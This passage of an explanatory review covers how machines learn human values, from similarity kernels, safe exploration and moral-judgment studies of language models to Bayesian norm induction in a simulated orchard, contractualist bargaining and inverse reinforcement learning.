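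The method also gives the uncertainty of each forecast. In the table, the learner's standard deviation for any action's score is 30 points before it receives any feedback.

| Similarity to the action scored −40 | Similarity to the action scored −20 | Forecast for the new action | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −30 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | −24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −5 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

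For an action unlike any of the known ones, the learner predicts the average score and remains as uncertain as it was at the start. The divisor $1 + c$ stops it from counting the same evidence twice. If the two known actions were near duplicates, with a similarity of 0.9, the forecast in the top row would be −19 instead of −30.

Weighted sums are a special case of this method. If a modeller describes cases by features that are present or absent, and gives every feature's weight the same independent normal prior, the similarity between two cases is proportional to the number of features they share. But a kernel can also come from people's ratings of similarity or from a language model, without a list of features.

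### Trying actions without causing harm

A robot that learns from feedback has to act before it knows what its owner values, so its mistakes can do real damage. Researchers use the term "safe exploration" for learning by trial while avoiding harmful actions.

Thompson sampling is a common way to choose actions during learning. At each step, the learner draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that hypothesis. The learner therefore favours actions that are probably good but still tries some it is unsure about.

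The simplest version learns about each action separately. Suppose every outcome is either good or bad, and the learner starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. If it has tried one action four times, with three good outcomes, and has never tried a second, Thompson sampling has a one-in-three chance of picking the untried action next. This is true even if the untried action is robbery, because what the learner knows about other actions doesn't affect its beliefs about robbery.

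A kernel makes such mistakes less likely. Suppose the robot has to choose between the action with a forecast of −30 and one that resembles nothing it knows, and it has tried neither. It will pick the first only about 20% of the time, compared with half the time without a kernel. That may still be too often if the action could seriously hurt someone, because Thompson sampling treats harm as a low score and has no special rule against risking it.

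### Does the learner see the same similarities as people?

Wynn and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) tested whether a learner does better when its kernel is closer to people's sense of similarity. They call this closeness representational alignment and measure it as the rank correlation between two sets of similarity ratings.

Their mathematical analysis shows that errors in a kernel affect forecasts most when they concern the similarities between known and new actions. Suppose the new action has a true similarity of 0.6 to both known actions, so the right forecast is −30. If the robot's kernel sets that similarity at 0.4, the forecast is −20, which is wrong by 10 points. If the kernel instead overestimates the similarity between the two known actions by the same amount, at 0.4 rather than 0.2, the forecast is about −26, which is wrong by only 4. The second error matters less because similarities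 among known actions only correct for overlap in the evidence, while similarities between known and new actions determine how much each judgment affects the forecast.

For the main experiments, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. They asked people to rate how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and asked another 200 people to rate the similarity of pairs of actions. They also derived alternative kernels from 20 language models, using either the models' numerical representations of the descriptions or their direct ratings of similarity.

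A simulated learner then had 1,000 steps to learn the scores of 25 of the actions. At each step it saw ten of them, chose one by Thompson sampling and received a number close to the average human rating. In a second phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without learning any more. These experiments used kernel regression, which makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process but doesn't estimate their uncertainty.

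Learners whose kernels were closer to people's chose better among the new actions. For morality, representational alignment had a correlation of 0.63 with average score and −0.69 with the number of bad actions, those people rated below 50. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other qualities people had rated, including honesty, loyalty and popularity. The table gives the correlations between alignment and average score for five of the ten qualities.

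| Quality | Known actions | New actions | New actions, alignment on known–known pairs only | New actions, alignment on known–new pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

As the analysis predicted, alignment on pairs of one known and one new action mattered most for nine of the ten qualities. This may be partly because there are 625 such pairs and only 300 pairs of known actions, so the researchers could measure alignment on the mixed pairs more precisely.

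Difficulty was the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because how hard an action is depends too much on the individual for a shared sense of similarity to help. That explanation is not fully convincing, because a learner that used the human similarity ratings directly did well on difficulty, averaging 66 on new actions, compared with 43 for a learner whose kernel compared only the length of the descriptions.

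The results on safety during learning were also mixed for morality. Learners with better-aligned kernels took slightly more bad actions in the first phase (correlation 0.14). According to Wynn and colleagues, most of these actions scored just below the cutoff of 50, and the better-aligned learners took far fewer very bad actions.

The length kernel came from a control experiment, in which the researchers also rewarded a learner for choosing long descriptions. In the first phase, the length kernel did better at this than the human kernel, averaging 80 against 70. When the reward was morality, the length kernel led to 594 bad actions in 1,000 steps and the human kernel to 38. So human similarity ratings help more with some tasks than with others. But on new actions, the length kernel was slightly worse than the human kernel even at predicting length. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the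 length kernel's sensitivity to the choice of held-back actions.

All this evidence comes from 20 language models and a single set of 50 actions. The ten qualities are not independent tests, because people probably also find compassionate actions moral. The language models also differed in many ways besides alignment. To deal with this last problem, the researchers gradually mixed the human ratings into each model's kernel, and performance improved for every model. In simulations with artificial scores, a sufficiently distorted kernel did worse than learning about each action separately.

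The "personalization" in these experiments fits the learner to known cases but not to any one person, because each score and similarity rating is an average across 20 or more people. The experiments do not test whether a person's own similarity ratings would predict their values better than the average ratings do.

The learner in these experiments also started with no moral knowledge, unlike current language models. When the researchers let nine language models choose actions by reading the descriptions, most averaged less than one immoral action. Alignment then made little difference to their scores, with a correlation of 0.1.

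### When wording is a poor guide

Language models can supply similarity ratings cheaply, but the ratings may depend more on wording than on meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 descriptions of good and bad acts and altered the meaning of each by changing a few words. They asked 374 people and four language models to rate the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

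| Original and altered act | People's ratings | GPT-4o mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, then rats | −2.8, then 1.2 | −4.0, then −1.6 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | −2.9, then 0.5 | −3.9, then −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, then rightfully convicted ones | 2.6, then −1.4 | 3.9, then 3.8 |

On average, altering the descriptions moved people's ratings by 2.2 points and the models' by 0.4 to 1.3. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher for the original descriptions, but at 0.64 or lower for the altered ones.

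A kernel based on wording would produce the same kind of mistake. If a learner's only data is people's rating of −2.8 for the cat traps, and its kernel gives the rat traps a similarity of 0.95 to them, it will predict −2.7 for the rat traps, which people rated 1.2. All four models are now old, and stronger ones may detect such changes. Some of the altered sentences were also very odd, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito.

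Actions can also be morally alike but worded differently. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, give the examples of "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed", which annotators had both labelled as subversion of authority. The researchers trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to assign such moral labels to situations. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000 barely improved its accuracy on new situations, although more data did help it tell positive from negative text.

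They also trained two larger models to make moral judgments and compared new situations with the training examples. For at least 97% of new situations, a model gave higher probability to the judgments from examples it represented as more similar. These models therefore seem to generalise somewhat like a kernel method. But the similarity measure also depended on how well the model had learned each example. Common verdicts are both easy to learn and probable for any new situation, so the figure may exaggerate the role of similarity.

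Better measures of similarity may come from how a model applies values to particular cases. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained language models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the models' internal activity when they applied the two values in context predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.45, though that was still well below the maximum of about 0.89 possible for any such symmetrical measure.

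### Sorting one action into contexts

The same action can also deserve different verdicts in different circumstances. For example, people judge a punch differently when it is thrown in self-defence. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) presents COMETH, a system that learns which circumstances change the verdict on an action. It puts scenarios in the same context when people judge them alike, even if their wording is very different.

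The researchers wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying for self-interest. Each of 101 participants read 50 of the 300 scenarios and answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" to each, so each scenario received about 17 judgments on average.

COMETH goes through an action's scenarios one at a time. It compares the proportions of the three answers for a scenario, $p$, with the average proportions in each existing context, $q$, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

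$$D(p, q) = \sum_r p(r)\,\ln\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of proportions are identical. The scenario joins the context with the smallest divergence if that divergence is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new context. COMETH also merges contexts that have become very similar.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% of participants blamed the farmer, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. These responses had a divergence of about 0.06 from one context's averages of 8%, 33% and 59%, so the scenario was added to that context. Averages of 60%, 25% and 15% would have given a divergence of about 0.57.

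With only 17 answers per scenario, even a scenario that truly belonged to a context would exceed the divergence threshold of 0.12 by chance about 13% of the time. The researchers chose the threshold using simulated scenarios with 1,000 judgments each, for which this almost never happens. A fully Bayesian version would replace the fixed threshold with the probability that two scenarios share a context, so its conclusions would be more tentative when there are few judgments.

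A new scenario has no judgments to compare, so COMETH infers the context from the description. A language model lists features that distinguish the contexts, such as "armed attacker", and checks which ones are present. COMETH learns a weight for each feature and uses a softmax to turn the weighted scores into probabilities. For the farmer, the correct context gets about 38%, the next most probable 28% and the other three 34% together. COMETH then predicts the most common judgment in the most probable context, instead of averaging over all five contexts to get a predictive probability.

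Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, and that language models asked directly did so about 30% of the time. The second figure appears to count unusable answers as wrong, and the two smaller models gave many of those. Qwen 80B, the only model that always answered in the required form, scored 44–46% by itself and 57–63% as part of COMETH. Its results also varied greatly between actions:

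| Action | Qwen 80B alone | Qwen 80B with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| Lying for self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |

COMETH made the model much better on three actions and worse on the other three. The gains may partly reflect an uneven comparison, because COMETH learned from human judgments on other scenarios and the plain model was given none. A fairer test would give both the same judgments. The language model also wrote its list of features after it was given the scenarios already sorted into contexts, apparently including those later held back for testing, so COMETH might do less well on entirely new scenarios.

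Most of COMETH's errors seem to come from identifying the context. When human judgments determined a scenario's context, the most common answer in that context matched the scenario's own most common answer about 90% of the time. This fell to 60% when COMETH had to identify the context from the listed features. For some actions, features that the researchers wrote by hand worked better. K-means, a standard clustering method, also reached about 90% when it grouped scenarios by human judgments, and it used fewer groups, though they were less stable.

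### When similar cases deserve different verdicts

Similar cases deserve different verdicts when they differ in a morally relevant way, so a learner needs to know which differences are relevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* by changing one aspect of a dilemma at a time. They made the benefits of breaking a moral rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

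In a survey of 132 people on 20 dilemmas, close relationships raised participants' willingness to break the rule by 12 percentage points, vivid suffering by 11 and explicit benefits by 8. Most of the 22 language models tested responded most strongly to explicit benefits instead.

A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to changes in them as people did. OpenHermes 2.5, an older model, agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but vivid suffering tended to change its answers most in the dilemmas where it changed people's answers most, with a correlation of 0.61. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with people on half of the originals, the correlation was 0.20. These figures are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that researchers should test agreement on known cases separately from responses to changes in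 context.

A good learner should also ignore differences that don't matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test in which a language model changes one detail of a dilemma that is meant to be morally irrelevant, such as the weather or the time of day. The verdict should stay the same. But the time of day sometimes matters. A farmer who shoots a stranger near his barn late at night may have more reason to feel threatened than one who does so at noon, and "late at night" is one of the features COMETH recorded for that scenario.

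A kernel can reflect such judgments by giving some differences more weight than others. Suppose two cases of euthanasia are identical except that only one of the patients consented, and the kernel gives them a similarity of 0.95. If the learner has been given a score of −40 for the case without consent, it will predict −38 for the other. If the kernel gives consent more weight and so reduces the similarity to 0.2, the prediction rises to −8.

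A learner whose only data is that people condemn one case will never predict approval of another, unless the similarity between the two is negative. To predict that consent reverses the verdict, it needs either a judgment on a case with consent or a prior belief that consent can have that effect. COMETH had such judgments, and in one of its analyses explicit consent moved euthanasia scenarios into a context that people mostly supported.

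People may also disagree about which differences between cases matter. Suppose half think that someone may break a rule to protect a relative but not a stranger, and the other half think the relationship is irrelevant. A learner trained on average scores will predict a moderate effect of family ties, which is wrong for everyone. To fit one person, it would have to learn both which cases that person regards as alike and how they score them. This would also help it interpret their behaviour, since people with the same values may act differently if their concepts differ.

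## Learning the norms a group shares

Unlike the robot that learned from its owner's scores, a newcomer to a village or an office often has to work out the rules by watching people who never explain them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) proposes that a newcomer can do this by assuming that other people pursue their own interests within a set of rules they all share. For example, self-interest can't explain why a hungry villager walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, but a rule against taking them can.

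The hierarchical models described earlier let each person's values vary around a group average. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner instead assumes that everyone recognises the same norms, so it can combine evidence from everyone it observes.

### Writing norms as rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the idea in a simulated orchard. Agents gain a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and an appearance that marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

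A Markov game is a mathematical description of several agents in a shared world, where what happens next depends only on the current state and on what they all do. In a norm-augmented Markov game, each agent also has beliefs about the shared norms and pays a cost for breaking norms it believes in. If agent $i$ gives norm $\nu$ a probability of $P_i(\nu)$ and the cost of breaking it is $C_i(\nu)$, the agent's reward becomes

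$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

Here $R_i$ is the ordinary reward from apples and actions, and $\nu(h)$ is 1 if the agent's behaviour so far breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. In the main experiment, the agents approximate this sum by following a norm in full once its probability reaches 0.95 and ignoring it until then.

A prohibition consists of an action and the result that makes the action wrong. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a time limit:

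$$\text{Prohibition: } \langle\, \text{Move}(m,c),\ \ \text{Apple}(c) \wedge \text{Foreign}(c) \,\rangle$$

$$\text{Obligation: } \langle\, \text{Dirt}(r) > 0.3 \wedge \text{Cleaner}(m),\ \ \text{Cleaned}(m,r),\ \ 20 \,\rangle$$

The prohibition forbids an agent from moving to a cell that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. The obligation requires a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps of it becoming more than 30% dirty.

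### Updating the belief in one norm

The learner judges a candidate norm using Bayes' rule, comparing how probable an observed action would be if the norm existed and if it didn't. It calculates these probabilities using the softmax rule with $\beta$ set to 1. To work out the reward each action would lead to, including any penalty for breaking the norm, the learner plans as if it were the other agent.

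Suppose that an agent next to an apple in someone else's territory can take it or step past it, and that later rewards are ignored. Each candidate norm starts with a probability of 0.05, and breaking it carries a penalty of 1. Without a norm against taking the apple, taking it is worth 0.99 and stepping past is worth −0.01, so the agent steps past with probability 0.27. With the norm, the penalty cancels the reward, so both actions are worth −0.01 and the agent steps past with probability 0.5.

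| What the agent does | Probability if the norm exists | Probability if it doesn't | Effect on the odds | Belief in the norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps past the apple | 0.50 | 0.27 | × 1.86 | 0.089 |
| Takes the apple | 0.50 | 0.73 | × 0.68 | 0.035 |

After the learner sees agents step past such apples ten times, the probability passes 0.95 and the learner starts to follow the norm too. An agent that steps past an empty cell provides no evidence, because it had nothing to gain there.

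A full Bayesian learner would consider every possible combination of norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's list has 68 candidates, which makes 2⁶⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁰. Their learner instead updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one that might be in force, so each observation requires 68 small updates.

### Real norms and invented ones

In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The agents followed five of the 68 norms (two prohibitions and three obligations). Average recall, the share of these five that the learner adopted, reached 0.83. Average precision, the share of the learner's adopted norms that were among those five, was 0.32. The table converts these averages into approximate numbers of norms.

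| Steps | Recall | Precision | Real norms adopted, out of 5 | False norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

With more evidence, the learner found more of the real norms but also inferred more false ones. Some of the false norms arose because the learner updated each norm separately. The list contains seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30% to 60% dirt. A cleaner who obeys the 30% version will usually obey the other six, so all seven gain support. A learner that considered combinations of norms would give the other versions little support, because one version already explains the cleaning.

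Other false norms came from facts about the environment. Learners concluded, for example, that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The river never got that dirty because the agents kept cleaning it. Agents who believed in such a norm would presumably also keep the river clean, so the cleaning seemed to support the norm.

The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but after 300 steps the average belief in it was only about 0.4. A farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence that no duty existed. The farmer's attempts probably gave it little evidence for the duty. The agents discount future rewards by 10% per step, so fulfilling a duty ten steps away is worth only about 35% as much as fulfilling one immediately. Under the model, a farmer with the duty is therefore only slightly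 more likely to step towards the cleaner than away.

The five real norms benefited the group. With them, total reward kept rising and most fields stayed productive, while without them the fields quickly dried out.

### How norms survive, disappear and emerge

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave the agents limited lifespans. Six agents lived in the orchard, two for each role, and whenever one died, a newcomer with almost no belief in any norm replaced it. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600.

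A newcomer could learn the prohibition from all five other agents, but could learn the duties of its role only from the one other agent in that role. Every 10 steps, each agent also chose at random which norms to follow, in proportion to its beliefs. Suppose an agent gives a duty a probability of 0.8 and needs 30 steps to fulfil it. It has to select the duty three times in a row, which happens only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). If its replacement sees so many abandoned attempts that it gives the duty a probability of only 0.6, it will succeed about 22% of the time, and the next generation will have even less to learn from.

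In the last experiment, three learners started without any norms and gradually agreed on some. The most common included a useful duty for egalitarians to clean the river. But agents also agreed not to move when the river was very dirty, and in nearly half of the 13 runs they agreed not to move while facing east. An agent that tries out a pointless norm gives up rewards, and the others take this as evidence that the norm exists. Once they believe in it, their aversion to breaking it motivates them to comply, which gives everyone more evidence. The update doesn't depend on whether the norm does any good, so a norm can become widely held without being a good one.

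### Norms, habits and punishments

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn norms from punishments. Each agent has a classifier that learns which behaviour the group approves of, and a motivation to punish as the group does. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that learning conventions by trial and error can take millions of steps, compared with 300 for their learner. Their learner can also learn a norm that everyone obeys, even though nobody then has a reason to punish anyone. Because it stores norms as explicit rules, it can apply them in new situations.

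The comparison of learning speeds is a little unfair, since the Bayesian learner begins with much more knowledge. It has an accurate model of the orchard, knows what the other agents want and has a list of candidate norms that includes all the real ones. A trial-and-error learner has to make up for lacking this knowledge with experience.

The Bayesian learner also can't distinguish a norm from a habit, because its hypotheses don't include habits. Suppose one agent always steps past other people's apples out of habit, and another always takes them. In the two-action example, each pair of observations, one from each agent, multiplies the odds of a norm by 1.86 × 0.68, or about 1.27. After 25 pairs, the learner assigns the norm a probability above 95%, even though half the observations were violations. This happens because agents following a norm in this example would also take about half of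 such apples. If the learner compared the two agents, it would find that each behaves consistently but differently from the other.

*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) also assumes that self-interested agents share norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes distinguishing individual norms from society's norms as an open problem. Punishment can help, because people tend to punish others for breaking a norm but not for lacking a habit. It can also help distinguish norms from behavior explained by the environment. If villagers never swim in a river, a newcomer may not know whether the reason is a taboo or crocodiles until someone swims and the others react.

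Recent tests of language models show how hard it can be to use such evidence. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins a group of language-model agents who discuss exam questions. The others share their answers only if the newcomer follows a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol. When individual members also had harmless habits, newcomers copied those too, and the systems that followed the norm best also copied the most. Other habits made the task harder, such as writing a sonnet before answering within a 200-word limit. Newcomers still copied them, and their accuracy and compliance with the norm both dropped sharply. Children, by contrast, copy unnecessary actions less when copying has a downside.

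Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, gave newcomers 200 steps to learn one of 50 arbitrary norms in a simulated café, shop or similar place. A red cross marked anyone who broke the norm. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, later completed its task without a violation 55% of the time. The best human score on each norm averaged 88%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44%, but 91% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it.

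The models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from other agents' compliance. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol treated keeping its distance from members of other groups as a norm. It then saw other agents break this supposed norm in 173 moves without a penalty, but dropped it only after receiving a penalty itself. Since *NormGym* penalises every violation, one such move should have been enough to rule the norm out. In the orchard, the learner made almost the opposite mistake and read too much into other agents' behaviour. Li and colleagues did not test a Bayesian rule learner, so it isn't clear how one would compare.

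Their results on habits were also better than those in *Reading the Room*. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit. The model still performed perfectly on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. The red crosses may explain the difference, since newcomers in the discussion groups learned of a violation only when they received "No response." instead of an answer.

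### Reasoning about what everyone could accept

Someone who knows all the local norms can still meet a case where following them seems pointless, or where none of them applies. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that people then consider what everyone affected would agree to. An actual negotiation would be ideal but usually takes too much time and effort, so people rely on quicker, easier approximations, which is why the theory is called "resource-rational".

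One standard for a good agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains. Suppose Ann and Bob have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Bob. Giving Bob all ten produces the largest total, $20, but Ann gains nothing and has no reason to agree. If they take five each, Ann gains $5 and Bob gains $10, and the product of 50 is the highest possible.

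People can approximate such an agreement by imagining the negotiation, or by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The cheapest method is to reuse an earlier agreement in the form of a rule. Levine and colleagues expect people to make more effort when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high or when they might gain from renegotiating. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, express the choice between methods as

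$$\max_m \; E\left[\,\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that method $m$ produces, $\Delta u_i$ is person $i$'s gain from it and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Suppose a rule has an expected benefit of 6 and costs almost nothing, while an imagined negotiation has a benefit of 7 and costs 2. The rule is better, by 6 to 5. If the benefits are ten times as large, negotiation is better, by 68 to 60.

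Some evidence suggests that people judge whether an act is acceptable by imagining what those affected would agree to. In one experiment, participants considered someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. They tended to find this acceptable if the neighbour's share of the money was large enough that the neighbour would have agreed. A model of this imagined bargaining predicted their judgments better than models based on rules or on total welfare.

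The evidence about language models is weaker. Levine, Franklin and colleagues tested several models on 240 cases, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. Models told to apply rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on those where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both, but wrote the longest answers. However, the researchers wrote the cases and defined the right answer as the one a negotiation would reach, so the negotiation method had a built-in advantage.

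Contractualism mostly supplements rule learning. Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that people learn many norms by observation, and their theory explains where those norms came from and when to make exceptions. It could also reduce the number of false norms a learner adopts. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner gives every candidate norm a prior of 0.05. Nobody would benefit from agreeing to a rule against moving while facing east, so the learner could give that rule a prior of 0.001 instead. It would then need 16 observations as strong as those in the apple example to adopt the rule, rather than ten. The prior shouldn't be much lower than that, because real groups enforce arbitrary rules about dress and manners.

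A learner could also infer a rule's purpose by asking why people would have agreed to it. For example, people would agree to queue in a coffee shop because queues spread the waiting fairly. A customer who received the wrong drink has already waited, so most people would let her go to the front, but they wouldn't let someone who is just in a hurry do the same. Levine, Chater and colleagues present this kind of inference as a prediction that still needs testing.

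The two approaches give competing explanations of how people make exceptions. Nichols's account says that people learn what a rule covers from examples of violations, while the contractualist account says that they can recognise an exception without having seen one like it. Researchers could test this by teaching all participants a new rule from the same examples, then varying whether the person the rule protects would gain from an exception. A learner who relied only on the examples would treat these cases alike.

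Agreement is also an incomplete guide to what people think is right. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) objects that the mental effort available to people does not by itself determine whether they follow a rule or imagine a bargain. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that bargaining favours whoever can more easily walk away. A desperate worker may accept terrible pay because the alternative is worse, but many people would still call the arrangement wrong. Infants can't bargain, yet parents feel strong duties towards them.

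## Inferring values from actions and from other values

The newcomer in the simulated orchard already knew what the other agents wanted and only had to infer their rules. An observer of real people usually has to infer what they want as well. People also act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. If a shopper called Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, he may like anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx (2025) uses this example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* to show why an observer needs to consider beliefs and desires together.

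### Working back from an action

In inverse planning, the observer assumes that people choose actions they believe will get them what they want. The observer uses Bayes' rule to work back from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe this as "running the principle of rationality in reverse". They note that many combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge.

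Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that Ben wants tuna and a 10% chance that he wants anchovies. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that he has mistaken the can for tuna. He takes a can with probability 0.9 if he thinks it holds what he wants, and with probability 0.05 otherwise.

| What Ben wants | What he thinks is in the can | Probability before he acts | Probability that he takes the can | Probability after he takes it |
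|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovies | Anchovies | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Anchovies | Tuna | 0.01 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| Tuna | Anchovies | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Tuna | Tuna | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The observer concludes that there is a 0.60 probability that Ben wants tuna. If she had assumed that he knew what was in the can, she would have given anchovies a probability of 0.67.

People seem to reason in this way about simple actions. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed 16 people animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, the student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appeared.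 The researchers compared people's ratings for 73 such scenarios with the predictions of four models:

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Infers beliefs and desires together | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues such as the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

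Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at predicting judgments about desires too. The researchers excluded five other scenarios because the student's path didn't fit any rational plan. The results are therefore little evidence of how people interpret irrational behaviour, and they concern preferences about lunch rather than moral values.

### The machine version

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to machines. A reward function gives a number to each situation, and the learner infers this function from what someone does over time. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version that gives a posterior probability to every possible reward function. Their noisy choice rule says that in situation $s$, a person with reward function $R$ takes action $a$ with probability

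$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha\,Q^*(s,a,R)}$$

This is the softmax rule with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. $Q^*$ is the immediate reward plus the rewards the person can expect later by acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. For example, an evening of revision may have a reward of −2 but lead to passing an exam, which has a reward of 10. If the later reward counts for 90% of its value, revising is worth −2 + 9 = 7. A student may therefore revise every evening despite disliking it.

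Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability distribution over reward functions because quite different ones often explain the same behaviour. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from an earlier method that gave a single answer. The simulated agents made mistakes, either because they hadn't finished learning or because they didn't plan far enough ahead.

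Economists developed much the same mathematics independently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and machine learning both arrive at the softmax rule but interpret it differently. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see all their reasons. Much of the machine learning work instead builds a preference for varied choices into the person's goals. Rawat and Rust also describe a project that applied the method to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh considerations such as traffic, distance and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

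### When two reward functions predict the same choices

Even if people choose exactly according to the softmax rule, their behaviour doesn't determine what they find rewarding. Suppose a woman takes a bus to the last stop every Sunday to visit her grandmother. One explanation is that being with her grandmother is worth 10 to her and the journey is worth 0. Another is that boarding the bus is worth 10, staying on to the last stop is worth 0, and getting off early is worth −10.

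Both explanations make the full trip worth 10 and a trip that ends early worth 0, so they predict the same choices at every point. But if the bus company moves the last stop to a shopping centre, the first explanation gives her no reason to board, while the second predicts that she will keep taking the bus.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is the only ambiguity left when the learner knows how the environment works, how much the person discounts the future and what the person would do in every situation. Mathematically, the learner can assign any number to each situation, then adjust each action's reward by adding the discounted number for the next situation and subtracting the number for the current one. In the bus example, the number is 10 for being on the bus and 0 for every other situation. Watching the same person in different environments can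 resolve this ambiguity, as the change of route does here.

### Separating what people want from how badly they choose

A more serious ambiguity arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the person's values into actions and includes any biases. They prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour if the observer can choose any planner.

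Consider a man who gives money to a charity every month. All of the following accounts predict his behaviour perfectly:

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| The charity having more money | He does what serves his values best |
| The charity having less money | He does what serves his values worst |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine |
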